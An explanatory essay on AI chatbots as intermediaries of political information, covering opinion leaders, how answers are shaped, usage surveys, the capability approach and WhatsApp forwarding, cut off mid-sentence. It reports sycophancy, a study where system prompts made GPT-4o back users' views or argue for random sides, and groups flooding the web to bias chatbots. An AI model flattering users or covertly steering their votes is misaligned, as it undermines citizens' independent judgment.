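# AI assistants as intermediaries of citizens' political information and agency

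## What AI assistants do between citizens and politics

An AI assistant is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. People use them mostly for work, study and household matters, but some also ask them about politics, such as what a bill would change, whether a forwarded message is true, how two parties differ on housing, or how to word a letter to the council. The assistant then acts as an intermediary, which is a person, outlet or system that stands between citizens and public life and selects, explains or passes on information.

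People have long relied on intermediaries to learn about politics. Hardly anyone reads bills or sits through committee hearings, so most of what people know about politics comes from newspapers, broadcasters, parties and one another.

### From opinion leaders to assistants

The classic account of how people inform one another began with a study of the 1940 US presidential campaign. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly over several months. They expected to see radio and newspapers changing votes but saw little of this. When asked what campaign material they had recently come across, voters mentioned conversations more often than radio or print. In *The People's Choice* (1944), the researchers proposed that ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow the news closely and whom others consult, and from them to everyone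 else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this idea, which became known as the two-step flow, in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of women in Decatur, Illinois. They found opinion leaders at every level of society, and the women whom others asked about fashion were often not the ones they asked about public affairs. Later researchers found that a good deal of news reaches people directly, and that conversation does more to interpret it than to deliver it.

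Many US voters still expect to get political information from people they know. In a poll of 1,892 registered US voters in May 2026, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 62% expected to learn about candidates from friends, family or colleagues, compared with 68% who expected to rely on news articles.

An assistant can take over that step. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, who spent hours in September going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Another voter might have called a relative. His conversation differed in several ways from one with an opinion leader.

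Only Johnson saw ChatGPT's replies, so nobody else could notice a mistake, and no journalist or rival candidate could respond. When a neighbour gives an opinion on the school board, other people hear it, and some of them will object.

It was also available at any hour, and he could ask about any contest for as long as he liked. This is part of the attraction. In a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 35% of respondents valued the sense that a chatbot could answer any question they had. A friend may know something about the Senate race but is unlikely to have a view on a judicial seat.

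ChatGPT fitted its answers to Johnson by sorting the candidates according to the principles he set out. Good opinion leaders also adapt to their listeners, but they have their own politics, which listeners usually know and can allow for.

The last difference appears only across many conversations. A country has many opinion leaders, whose errors and prejudices partly cancel out, but only a handful of widely used assistants. Each user gets a different answer, but the systems that produce the answers are shared, so a slant in one of them biases millions of conversations in the same direction. A single company can introduce or remove that slant.

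Search engines already had this last property. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, points out in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* (2025) that search engines return a list of sources from which the reader must choose, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer. With a chatbot, that choice has been made before the user reads anything.

Assistants do not necessarily replace opinion leaders. *'Who should I vote for?'* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of a New York Times report on the 2026 primaries, gives an example. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked an AI tool which candidates best matched his values. He then checked the picks with friends who were more involved in local politics, and they agreed with his reasoning. The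 assistant added a step to the flow of political information, but his friends remained part of it. His case doesn't show how many people check an assistant's picks this way.

### How a political answer comes about

Several parties have a hand in an assistant's answer before the user sees it, and each can change it.

Developers train the model on text from websites, books, articles and other sources, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how each passage continues. The model's information about a party therefore comes from what people have written about that party. People have written a lot about famous politicians and almost nothing about candidates for county office. The text collection also stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff, and the model has no later information unless it gets it some other way. The developers who choose the text can influence the model's answers,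 and so can anyone who writes a lot of it. Jakub Szymik, who heads a Polish foundation that monitors digital democracy, says in *When chatbots become political advisers*, an article from the Polish outlet XYZ, that disinformation groups flood the web with text to gain this influence. He adds that Wikipedia matters a great deal for chatbots' answers about politicians, at least American ones.

A model trained only to continue text makes a poor conversation partner, so developers train it further on human preferences. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted marks. Companies also write down principles and train the model to follow them. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be "objective by default", according to its *Election information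 and safeguards in 2026* (2026), and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) names comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers as the goal for Claude. At this stage, the raters and the people who write the principles decide what counts as balanced. Refusals also come largely from this training, as does a good part of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, since people tend to give good marks to answers they like. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models, which makes it hard to know what biases to look for.

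Then there are the company's hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt: a text that the model receives ahead of the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. It may set the tone, forbid certain topics or prescribe how to handle elections. Changing it requires no retraining, only an edit. Any firm, newspaper or party that builds its own service on someone else's model can write one too. An experiment shows how little it takes. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, used written instructions to turn GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, into an assistant that backed whatever the user already believed, and in another version into one that argued for a side picked at random. (Neither version moved participants' beliefs more than the ordinary one did.)

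For recent information, an assistant usually searches the web, reads some of the results and writes its answer from them. The answer therefore depends on the search engine's ranking, the owners of the pages and any partner whose data the company has chosen to favour. For the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT drew registration rules and polling places from the organisation Democracy Works and live vote counts from The Associated Press. American campaign strategists have begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. In Spain, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia put more than 1,200 questions to popular chatbots and found that they recommended the governing Socialist party, PSOE, most often. XYZ attributes this to the question-and-answer sections and tables on PSOE's websites, which its rivals mostly lacked. That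 may be right, but a governing party also gets more coverage elsewhere, and nobody seems to have separated the two effects.

An assistant's answer also depends on how much material it can find. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions. It found less detailed material on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and explained that it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. This was careful, but it still gave Johnson a fuller account of Capito than of Fetty Anderson.

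Finally, users shape the answers they get, often without meaning to. Each answer draws on everything typed earlier in the conversation, and some products also use notes kept from past conversations. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude refused at first. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, and got voter guides, a description of each race and a recommendation to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. A conservative neighbour with the same ballot would presumably have got different guides and a different recommendation. Rand warns that such tools show candidates through the voter's own lens. Batista worries that people come away more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

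Most assistants also choose their words partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. A user can seldom tell from the answer whether an odd claim came from old training data, a rater's preferences, the system prompt, a party's website or something the user wrote earlier in the conversation.

### How many people ask, and who they are

Surveys give quite different figures for how many people use chatbots for political information, depending on the question. The most careful early one covers the UK general election of 4 July 2024. In the four days after the vote, Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible voters, 1,024 of whom used chatbots. Of these users, 32% said they had asked a chatbot for information or advice on "UK current affairs or political issues" in the last four weeks, or 13% of all eligible voters surveyed. But when the same people were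 asked which of several sources, including newspapers, television and chatbots, they had used to find out about politics over the past four weeks, only 9% ticked chatbots. Someone who asked ChatGPT one question in June may well not think of it as a source of political news. The paper describes the 13% as people who sought information relevant to their electoral choice, which is a little generous, since the answer option also covered current affairs in general.

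Two years later the share had grown. Sayeh Yousefi, Ben Tappin and Jens Koed Madsen surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults for a study that the London School of Economics presented in *How AI is shaping elections* (2026). About one in five (20.3%) used chatbots to look for political information, and 24.6% got some from the AI summaries above Google's search results, according to XYZ. The most common reason was to check something they had read or heard elsewhere (35.8%), and 4.5% had asked directly whom to vote for in the local elections. XYZ compares the 20.3% with 9% in 2024, the lower of the two earlier figures, which gives a rise of about eleven points. Measured from the higher figure, 13%, the rise is about seven points.

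People in Scotland seem more hesitant. According to Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, 71% of respondents surveyed the week before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election had never used AI to learn about the election, though use was already considerable among young people.

Other surveys asked what people expected to do. Before the 2025 Dutch election, de León, Votta and colleagues asked 1,220 citizens whether they would turn to an AI tool such as ChatGPT for advice about candidates, parties or issues. One in ten said this was likely and 77% said it was unlikely. The Amsterdam researchers call this asking AI for "voting advice", but the question also covers someone who wants a pension proposal explained. In the US poll of May 2026, 15% of registered voters were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% were very unlikely to. People may end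 up using chatbots more or less than they say they will, and the US poll recruited respondents through online ads and text messages, which probably reaches people who are comfortable with chatbots.

Younger people are more likely to ask for such advice in every study that reports results by age. In the Netherlands, 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to do so, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those 55 and over. In the United States, the figures were 21% for people under 35 and 8% for those over 65. American voters of colour were also more likely than white voters to plan on using a chatbot (21% against 12%). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* concludes that the small group of voters who plan to use a chatbot could decide close races. But it also reports that only 9% of voters who had not yet chosen a party for Congress expected to consult one, which weakens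 that conclusion.

### What the conversation logs show

Companies can count conversations directly, and their counts are much lower than the survey figures. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. In the United States, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in a broad sense, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is rough, because it would come to only about 25 conversations in a sample of this size. It implies that around one in fifty election conversations contained such a request.

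*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's data for April and May, puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, about the same as home furnishing. That figure covers only conversations mainly about politics and public records, a much narrower class than those that touch on politics at all. Nearly half of the conversations counted ended in an explanation and 3% in advice or a recommendation. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and in the eight with enough data the political share rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later.

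The general election had a far bigger effect. On Election Day, 3 November 2026, about 10% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). That is ten times the election share of the sampled week. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. In the weeks before the 2024 US vote, election-related activity made up just over 1% of all use of Anthropic's products, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024).

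A survey figure of 32% and a log figure of 0.5% can both be right, because the survey counts people and the log counts conversations. Suppose 100 people each start 50 conversations in four weeks, and 32 of them ask about politics once. The survey figure would be 32%, but only 32 of the 5,000 logged conversations, or 0.64%, would be political. Heavy users also count for more in a log. Someone who talks to Claude forty times a day about software lowers the political share even if nobody has lost interest in politics.

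Each method has limitations. Survey respondents forget, and some may be reluctant to admit asking an AI about their vote. Anthropic's figures cover only its own product, whose most common uses are business and schoolwork, and users of ChatGPT or Meta AI may behave differently. The 0.01% figure is probably too low as well. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian, and it named one. It is unclear whether a classifier would count this as a request for a voting recommendation.

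### Measuring an effect

Surveys and logs cannot show how an assistant affects its users. Among Britons who consulted chatbots about politics in 2024, 40% felt that doing so had affected their intention to vote, and 79% of those felt encouraged to vote. But people who research an election are likely to vote anyway, and they are also younger than average, so comparing them with everyone else would not separate the chatbot's effect from other differences between the two groups.

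Random assignment deals with this. Researchers assign participants by chance to use an assistant or to do something else, such as an ordinary web search. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, political interest and traits that nobody thought to measure, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the treatment. The method fails if many more people drop out of one group than the other. In the British trial, where participants researched political topics with a chatbot or a search engine, 5.9% of the chatbot group and 7.3% of the search group left early, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

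Researchers measure results in different units, such as minutes, points on a seven-point scale or percentages, so they often convert effects into standard deviations to compare them. The standard deviation is a measure of how much results vary within a group. In the same trial, the chatbot group took 17.94 minutes on average over its research and the search group 19.82, a difference of 1.88 minutes. The standard deviations were 8.64 and 8.91 minutes. Dividing 1.88 by their average, about 8.8, gives an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. If the times followed a bell curve, the average chatbot user would have finished faster than about 58% of the search group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

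By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't reflect what is at stake. A 0.2 shift in how voters feel about a candidate could change the result of a close election, while saving two minutes on research hardly matters to anyone.

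## Political capabilities: what citizens need to be able to do

Judging whether an effect is good for citizens takes more than measuring its size. An assistant might save voters two minutes, teach them three facts or make them surer of their choice, and someone has to decide which of these matters. One way to decide is to look at whether citizens are actually able to do more with the assistant than without it. This is the idea behind the capability approach, a framework in political philosophy and economics. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen first set it out in *Equality of What?* (1979), and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it.

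### From resources to capabilities

A resource is a means, such as money, food, a newspaper or a bicycle. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* also lists voting in an election and taking part in a debate. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up.

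Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how much a person can do with a given resource. The usual example is a bicycle, which gives most people a way to get around, but not someone without legs, and is little help to someone who never learned to ride or whose village has no proper road. Some conversion factors are personal, such as health and skills. Others are social, such as public services and discrimination, or environmental, such as climate and distance. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a person without legs who finds the bicycle delightful but still lacks transport.

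Sen argues against judging how people are doing by their income or their satisfaction, as economists often do. Income leaves out conversion factors, the circumstances that affect what people can do with their resources. Satisfaction is unreliable because people who have had little for a long time learn to want little, a problem known as adaptive preferences. Nussbaum (2003) makes a similar point about politics in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*. Many citizens would not pay much for the right to vote, and some would want payment for voting, yet she counts the right as a fundamental entitlement. By the same reasoning, a survey showing that users like their assistant is weak evidence that it has made them more capable.

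Sen also separates capability from functioning, because the same behaviour can hide very different situations. A person who fasts and a person who starves eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. Similarly, turnout figures do not distinguish a citizen who stays at home from conviction from one who could not find out where to vote. In Nussbaum's example, the American Amish support everyone's right to vote but believe it is wrong to take part in political life, so compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. She therefore wants governments to secure the capability and let each person decide whether to use it.

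A legal right does not amount to a capability. Nussbaum notes that women in many countries have a legal right to vote but may face violence if they leave the house. A capability depends on a person's own abilities as well as on outside conditions. Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, points out that someone fit to vote cannot do so in a dictatorship without elections, while someone with Alzheimer's disease may be unable to vote in a free country.

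### Well-being and agency

Sen distinguishes a person's well-being, how well her own life is going, from her agency, her power to set aims and bring them about. Her aims may do nothing for her well-being, or even harm it. Crocker gives the example of someone on hunger strike against a military invasion, who is free to eat but sacrifices her well-being for an aim of her own. People often exercise agency this way in ordinary politics, though they give up less. A man might spend his free evenings campaigning for a bus route he will never use.

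How a result comes about matters for agency. In Sen's view, a person "forced to do exactly what she would have chosen to do anyway" lacks agency freedom, even though she gets the result she wanted. But she need not do everything herself. If someone else ends a famine that she would have ended if she could, her agency freedom grows. Crocker argues that the same holds when a senator she voted for casts the vote she would have cast. An assistant that picks her candidate could resemble either the senator or the person who forces her, and her ballot would look the same in both cases.

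Sen counts exclusion from political life as a deprivation in itself, whatever decisions result. Crocker thinks Sen could go further and explain that exclusion is a deprivation because the people who make the decisions are running part of the excluded person's life.

### Who draws up the list

Not every capability deserves protection, and Nussbaum names ten that do: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. The last has a material part, which covers property and work, and a political part, "being able to participate effectively in political choices that govern one's life". In her view, a society that leaves any citizen below a certain threshold on any of the ten is not fully just, however rich it is. She treats the list as open to revision and allows each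 country to spell out the items in its own way.

Sen has always declined to write such a list. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, warned against building "a mausoleum" for one. He argued that measuring poverty and assessing human rights call for different selections of capabilities, and that people have to choose and weigh them through public discussion in each context. He does not expect full agreement. Suppose four people think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health, respectively. All four would still prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy, so they can rank those options without agreeing on the exact weight.

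Nussbaum answers that freedom in general is no guide, because freedoms conflict. For example, rich people's freedom to make large campaign donations reduces the worth of everyone else's vote. She also does not want to leave the whole matter to each nation, since many traditional ideas of justice made women second-class citizens.

Nussbaum and Sen are closer than they sound, since she leaves the details to each country's public debate and he treats health, education and political liberty as urgent nearly everywhere. They disagree about how far to trust discussion among people whose wishes have adapted to unfair conditions. Sen's position also has a particular difficulty in politics, because people who cannot get a hearing cannot take part in the discussion that would decide whether getting a hearing belongs on the list. Some political capabilities therefore have to be settled before that discussion,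 which is a reason to side with Nussbaum at least on those.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a way to choose which capabilities matter. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she attacked "luck egalitarians", who want to compensate people for undeserved bad luck. She objected that under such a scheme people claim help on the ground that they are inferior to others, and those who help them express pity. Egalitarian movements had instead fought social orders in which some people dominate, exclude or despise others. Anderson therefore argued that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to take part as equal citizens in a democratic state. A passage on the blog Ratio Juris (2019) divides these capabilities among four parts of life: living as a human being, with food, shelter and medical care; taking part in production; acting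 as a citizen; and moving through civil society, including its parks, restaurants and markets.

On this view, it is not unjust in itself that some voters write better letters than others, but it becomes unjust if officials answer only the well-written letters.

### Five capabilities that voters named

These theories don't cover what a voter needs from a particular medium. To explore that question for *Rethinking Election Debates*, Coleman and Moss (2016) held twelve focus groups of eight people, aged 18 to 70, in and around Leeds. The groups included disengaged people who mostly did not vote, first-time voters, undecided voters, committed party supporters, advanced users of digital technology and people from the performing arts. In discussions lasting 60 to 90 minutes, participants first talked about Britain's televised election debates of 2010, between Gordon Brown, David Cameron and Nick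 Clegg, and then about what such debates should be like.

Coleman and Moss took a middle course in the dispute over lists. They did not want to impose a list from above, but they also worried that people's wishes would reflect the poor debates they were used to. So they had participants discuss the matter together and imagine something better, and then drew out the main themes with the help of democratic theory. Several participants compared a debate to a job interview, with the voters as employers. Five entitlements emerged, each beginning "I am entitled":

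1. "to be respected as a rational and independent decision-maker". Participants accepted that leaders would try to persuade them, but they objected to manipulation. One woman, a non-voter, felt that everything the leaders said came from behind "some kind of plastic sheet".
2. "to be able to evaluate political claims and make informed decisions". They wanted to know what a claim meant, whether it was accurate and fitted the leader's record, and whether the arguments added up to a plan for governing.
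3. "to be part of the debate as a democratic cultural event". Some had felt like onlookers. One woman said it was almost as if the leaders were sharing a personal joke.
4. "to communicate with and be recognised by the leaders who want to represent me". A performer suggested showing the leaders short films about 20 very different people.
5. "to be able to make a difference" in politics. Many thought the parties so alike that their choice hardly mattered.

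The participants came from one part of England and talked about one kind of event, and Coleman and Moss expect that the list might differ in other countries. Although nobody was discussing AI assistants, some participants asked for something quite like one. They wanted a tool to put political jargon into everyday language, and one disengaged woman imagined an app showing what a party had promised before it last governed and how much of that it had delivered. Most also recognised that whoever ran such a tool would need a great deal of public trust, because background information can mislead too. Few considered the debate broadcasters independent enough, and AI companies face the same doubt.

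Only one of the five mentions a debate, and its point, that citizens should be able to join in a shared public event, applies to political discussion in general. The five therefore give a workable standard for judging assistants:

| Capability | An assistant expands it when | An assistant erodes it when |
|---|---|---|
| Respect as an independent decision-maker | users get reasons and make the choice themselves | users get flattery or hidden steering |
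| Evaluating claims and deciding | users become better at judging the next claim | users get verdicts they cannot check |
| Being part of the debate | users bring more to discussions with other people | private chats take the place of those discussions |
| Communicating with leaders and gaining recognition | officials hear from people who would not have written | officials ignore letters they suspect a machine wrote |
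| Making a difference | users act, and their action has some effect | users feel they have done their part by chatting |

### Two voters with the same assistant

Suppose Clara and Ruth live in the same town and have the same free assistant on their phones. The assistant works best in Clara's first language. She has broadband at home, reads long texts easily and once got a street light repaired by writing to the council. Ruth speaks a regional language in which the assistant makes more mistakes. She buys mobile data in small bundles, as is common in countries such as Benin, and she reads slowly. She has learned from dealing with officials that complaints achieve nothing or cause trouble.

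Clara and Ruth both receive a message claiming that the mayor plans to close the market, and both ask the assistant about it. Clara reads the answer, opens two links, finds the council's minutes and writes to her councillor. Ruth gets a clumsier answer, can't spare the mobile data to open the links and doesn't write to anyone. Although they have equal access to the assistant, their capabilities are unequal, and conversion factors account for the entire difference.

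A developer or a phone company could change some of these. Spoken answers would help with reading, free data would help with cost, and better training in the regional language would reduce the mistakes. Ruth might then evaluate the rumour about as well as Clara. But her distrust of officials may be well founded, and in that case only the officials can remove it. Until they do, the assistant will help her judge claims but do little to get her a hearing.

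The assistant has not necessarily widened the gap between them. Clara could probably have found the minutes without it, while Ruth might have had nobody to ask. Finding out whether the gap has grown would require comparing how each woman manages now with how she managed before.

On election day, Clara and Ruth ask the assistant whom to vote for, and it names the same candidate to both. Suppose each would have picked this candidate given full information and time to think. Both then cast what one could call a correct vote, and as far as voting goes they have achieved the same functioning. But only Clara could have followed the reasons for the recommendation and rejected them. Ruth has a well-chosen vote without the capability to evaluate claims and make an informed decision. The candidate may well improve her life, so in Sen's terms her well-being may rise while her agency stays the same.

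Letting a machine choose is sometimes acceptable. Someone who can judge the candidates but hands over the task to save time keeps the capability as long as the skill does not fade from disuse, just as a person who fasts can still eat. As the example of the senator shows, Ruth also does not lose agency merely because someone else did the work. But she can find out which party the senator belongs to and vote the senator out, and she has no comparable control over the assistant or its maker. The danger for Ruth is that the assistant will make a mistake at the next election and she will have no way to notice.

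### Duties, measurement and knowledge tests

Peter Levine, who studies civic life at Tufts University, argues in *Where are citizens in the Capabilities Approach?* that capability theorists neglect citizens. In Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011), he says, governments, courts and legislators secure people's capabilities, while citizens play a small and constrained part. He argues that governments have no reason to act well unless people put pressure on them, so a theory of good government must explain where good citizens come from. The five entitlements are open to a similar objection, because they cover what citizens may expect but not what they owe. Someone who used an assistant to write more convincing lies about opponents might still do very well on all five.

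This criticism can be partly answered. Levine does not reject capabilities as a goal, but he wants citizens themselves to take on the obligation of securing them for one another. Sen's idea of agency already includes aims beyond a person's own advantage. Colom and Czajka's *Activating citizens* uses the capability approach to study how young people in western Kenya become politically active and what they need to act effectively, which is close to the account Levine finds missing. The point about duties still stands, because capabilities describe what people can do, not whether they use them decently.

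These capabilities are hard to measure because an opportunity that nobody takes can't be observed. Coleman, Moss and Martinez-Perez (2018), in *Studying Real-Time Audience Responses to Political Messages*, tried to measure them with a web app. Viewers of a televised debate in the 2015 British election campaign could press any of 20 statements, four for each capability, such as "S/he's speaking to us as if we're stupid". The 242 people who completed the experiment registered 51,934 responses in two hours, or about one per person every half minute. Some statements were ambiguous. Saying what people want to hear, for instance, can be a fault or a virtue. The team cut the list to ten for the next version.

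In a larger survey, conducted around a 2017 BBC programme in which Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn separately answered an audience's questions, researchers asked a panel of 2,500 people about the entitlements. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Debating the TV Debates* (2017), 65% of viewers agreed that the leaders had put their points clearly and 44% that they had given factual evidence, while 59% disagreed that the leaders understood people like them. Researchers can therefore turn the entitlements into survey questions, but the answers measure perceptions, which can differ among people who watched the same debate. After a debate in 2015, 50% of viewers aged 18 to 24 thought the leaders had given factual evidence, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over. The entitlement to make a difference in politics also lost some of its meaning when it became a question about whether the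 leaders offered a clear choice, because a voter can see a clear choice and still have no influence.

For research on assistants, a better method would be to give people a task. Researchers could test how well users judge a new claim without the assistant, or have them write to a public office and count the replies.

A knowledge test would be simpler still. The British trial that compared chatbots with search engines measured political knowledge. The questions in such tests have right answers, and researchers can compare the results across studies in standard deviations. Researchers can also use a test to identify people who feel well informed but are wrong, which they cannot do with the perception surveys. Coleman and Moss are wary of "information needs" that experts fix in advance. Someone has to pick the questions, and parties disagree about what voters need to know. A citizen can also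 know all the answers and have no way of acting on them. Test scores are good evidence of citizens' ability to evaluate claims, but very little evidence of whether anyone listens to them.

Philosophers have also begun to use the approach to assess AI tools in general. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, hold that a tool is ethically doubtful when it restricts central capabilities, even if it does nothing obviously immoral. They argue that AI tools can become bottlenecks because people increasingly reach education, credit and one another through them. They anticipate the objection that "protect capabilities" is as vague as the usual principles of AI ethics, such as respect for autonomy, and respond by looking at conversion factors. An auditor can ask which capability a tool should serve and then which conditions its users must meet to benefit.

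Ratti and Graves work this out for medicine, drawing on Nussbaum's list. Their method carries over easily to politics, but whoever applies it will first have to settle which political capabilities count. An audit of this kind would test the assistant in Ruth's language, on her phone and with her data allowance. Testing it on a fast office connection, in the language it handles best, would mostly show what it can do for Clara.

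## How forwarded political claims spread in encrypted messaging

Someone Clara and Ruth know probably sent them the message about the market. In much of the world, political news spreads this way, through messaging apps and especially WhatsApp, which Meta owns and more than two billion people use. Messages appear in the order they arrive, among birthday wishes and photographs of lunch, with no editor selecting them and no algorithm ranking them.

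### From a campaign's group to a family chat

Parties put a lot of work into these apps. The news outlet Rest of World reports that administrators affiliated with the BJP, India's ruling party, run more than 400 WhatsApp groups in Mandi, a town of 26,000 people. *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2022) examines the images in 533 closed groups that party workers ran in Uttar Pradesh. By one estimate, one in six Indian WhatsApp users has belonged to a political group.

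*AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) draws on 22,384 messages that 6,283 people posted in 47 politically active groups between February and June. One was a deepfake, a video fabricated with AI, in which Donald Trump endorsed uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), a new party. It appeared in a group of more than 500 members, and three people who belonged to several groups carried it from there into five other groups. Gondwe traced only part of the video's route, and none of the 47 groups was a family chat, so the next step is hypothetical. Suppose Sipho, a member of one of the five groups, forwards the video to his family, and his mother Nomsa watches it.

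To Nomsa, this is something Sipho sent. She cannot see the group it came from or the person who made it.

### What encryption hides and what forwarding removes

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipients read a message. Sipho's phone scrambles the video before sending it, and only the phones in the family chat hold the keys to unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers pass it on but cannot open it. The company therefore cannot compare the video with known fakes, delete it or attach a fact-check, as it could with a public post on Facebook. Journalists, fact-checkers and rival candidates cannot see it either, unless someone in the chat shows it to them.

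The gaps in end-to-end encryption differ from app to app. The Partnership for Information and Democracy's *Identifying Solutions to Protect Information Integrity on Private Messaging Platforms* (2026), a report for a group of 57 states, notes that WhatsApp's encryption does not cover public channels or metadata (such as who contacts whom, and when). Telegram applies end-to-end encryption only to calls and "secret chats" between two people, so the company can read most of what its users write. Signal protects metadata too. WhatsApp can still act on suspicious behaviour without reading messages. It told Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that it bans over 8 million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging.

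Encryption also does not protect messages from someone who has the phone. In their introduction to *WhatsApp in the World*, Udupa and Wasserman (2025) describe checkpoints in the English-speaking regions of Cameroon where officials demand passengers' phones and search them for "incendiary" messages.

When someone forwards a message, the app copies the content into the new chat but leaves out the name of whoever posted it first. According to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*, a page on an unofficial site that tracks the app, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up with every forward but does not record who forwarded it. WhatsApp can therefore label a message "forwarded many times", with a double arrow, once the count reaches five, even though the company cannot read the message. WhatsApp says the arrows show that the message did not originate with a close contact.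 Because the label depends on the count and not the content, a popular prayer and a fabricated video get the same arrows. The company told Mozilla that it had tried other label styles and found that more complex wording could work less well, particularly for people who read little.

Users can also easily reset the forwarding counter. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, reported that fact-checkers in Brazil saw people save pictures to their phones and send them again as new messages, which removed the forwarding label. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", 59% lacked the label.

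### Why a relative's message carries weight

When a message no longer shows who wrote it, the person who forwards it becomes its source. *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research on India and Indonesia, which suggests that who sends a message often matters more than whether it is credible. In the South African groups, members treated posts from administrators and respected people as credible whether or not they were accurate. Gondwe also argues that repetition made claims more believable, because a claim that appears in several groups looks as if several people have confirmed it. Three people had forwarded the Trump video between groups.

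Nomsa has good reason to think Sipho would not lie to her. But he did not make the video and may not have checked it, so his honesty is not evidence about Trump. The opinion leaders Lazarsfeld and Katz described at least followed the subjects people consulted them about, whereas a forwarded message gains credibility from the relative who sent it even if that relative knows nothing about the subject.

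Participants in an Indian experiment described below mistrusted information on WhatsApp more often than they trusted it, but still spent over three hours a day on the app.

### Forwarding limits and a simple model

Since WhatsApp cannot remove false messages, it has tried to slow down all forwarded ones. A small model, similar to the ones epidemiologists use for infections, shows when this can work:

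new recipients per recipient = chance of forwarding × chats per forward × people per chat

If the result is above 1, each round of forwarding reaches more people than the last, and if it is below 1, each round reaches fewer until the forwarding stops.

If 5% of recipients forward a message, each to five chats of 20 people, each recipient leads to an average of 0.05 × 5 × 20 = 5 new ones. A message posted in one chat of 20 reaches 100 people in the next round, then 500, then 2,500. If people can forward to only one chat, the average falls to 1, and the rounds stay the same size on average. If the chance of forwarding also falls to 4%, perhaps because the arrows marking forwarded messages make some people think twice, the average is 0.8. The rounds then shrink from 20 to 16 to about 13, and the message reaches about 100 people in all, including the original 20.

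WhatsApp has tightened its limits on forwarding in steps. Users could once forward a message to 20 or more chats at a time. The company began testing a lower limit in July 2018 (WhatsApp, *More changes to forwarding*, 2018) and set it at five chats for everyone in January 2019. Since April 2020, users can forward a message that has gone through five or more forwards to only one chat at a time. Since May 2022, they can forward any already forwarded message to only one group at a time.

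A forwarding limit restricts spread much more if it takes effect early. Under the 2020 rule alone, the message in the example would multiply by five in each of the first five rounds, reaching 62,500 people in the fifth before the one-chat limit applied. Under the 2022 rule, growth stops after the first round, at about 100 people per round, if everyone forwards only once. But a determined campaigner can forward the same message repeatedly.

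Chat size matters just as much. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, worked with messages that 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh donated from 5,953 groups. The median group had 104 members, which is enough to undo the one-chat limit:

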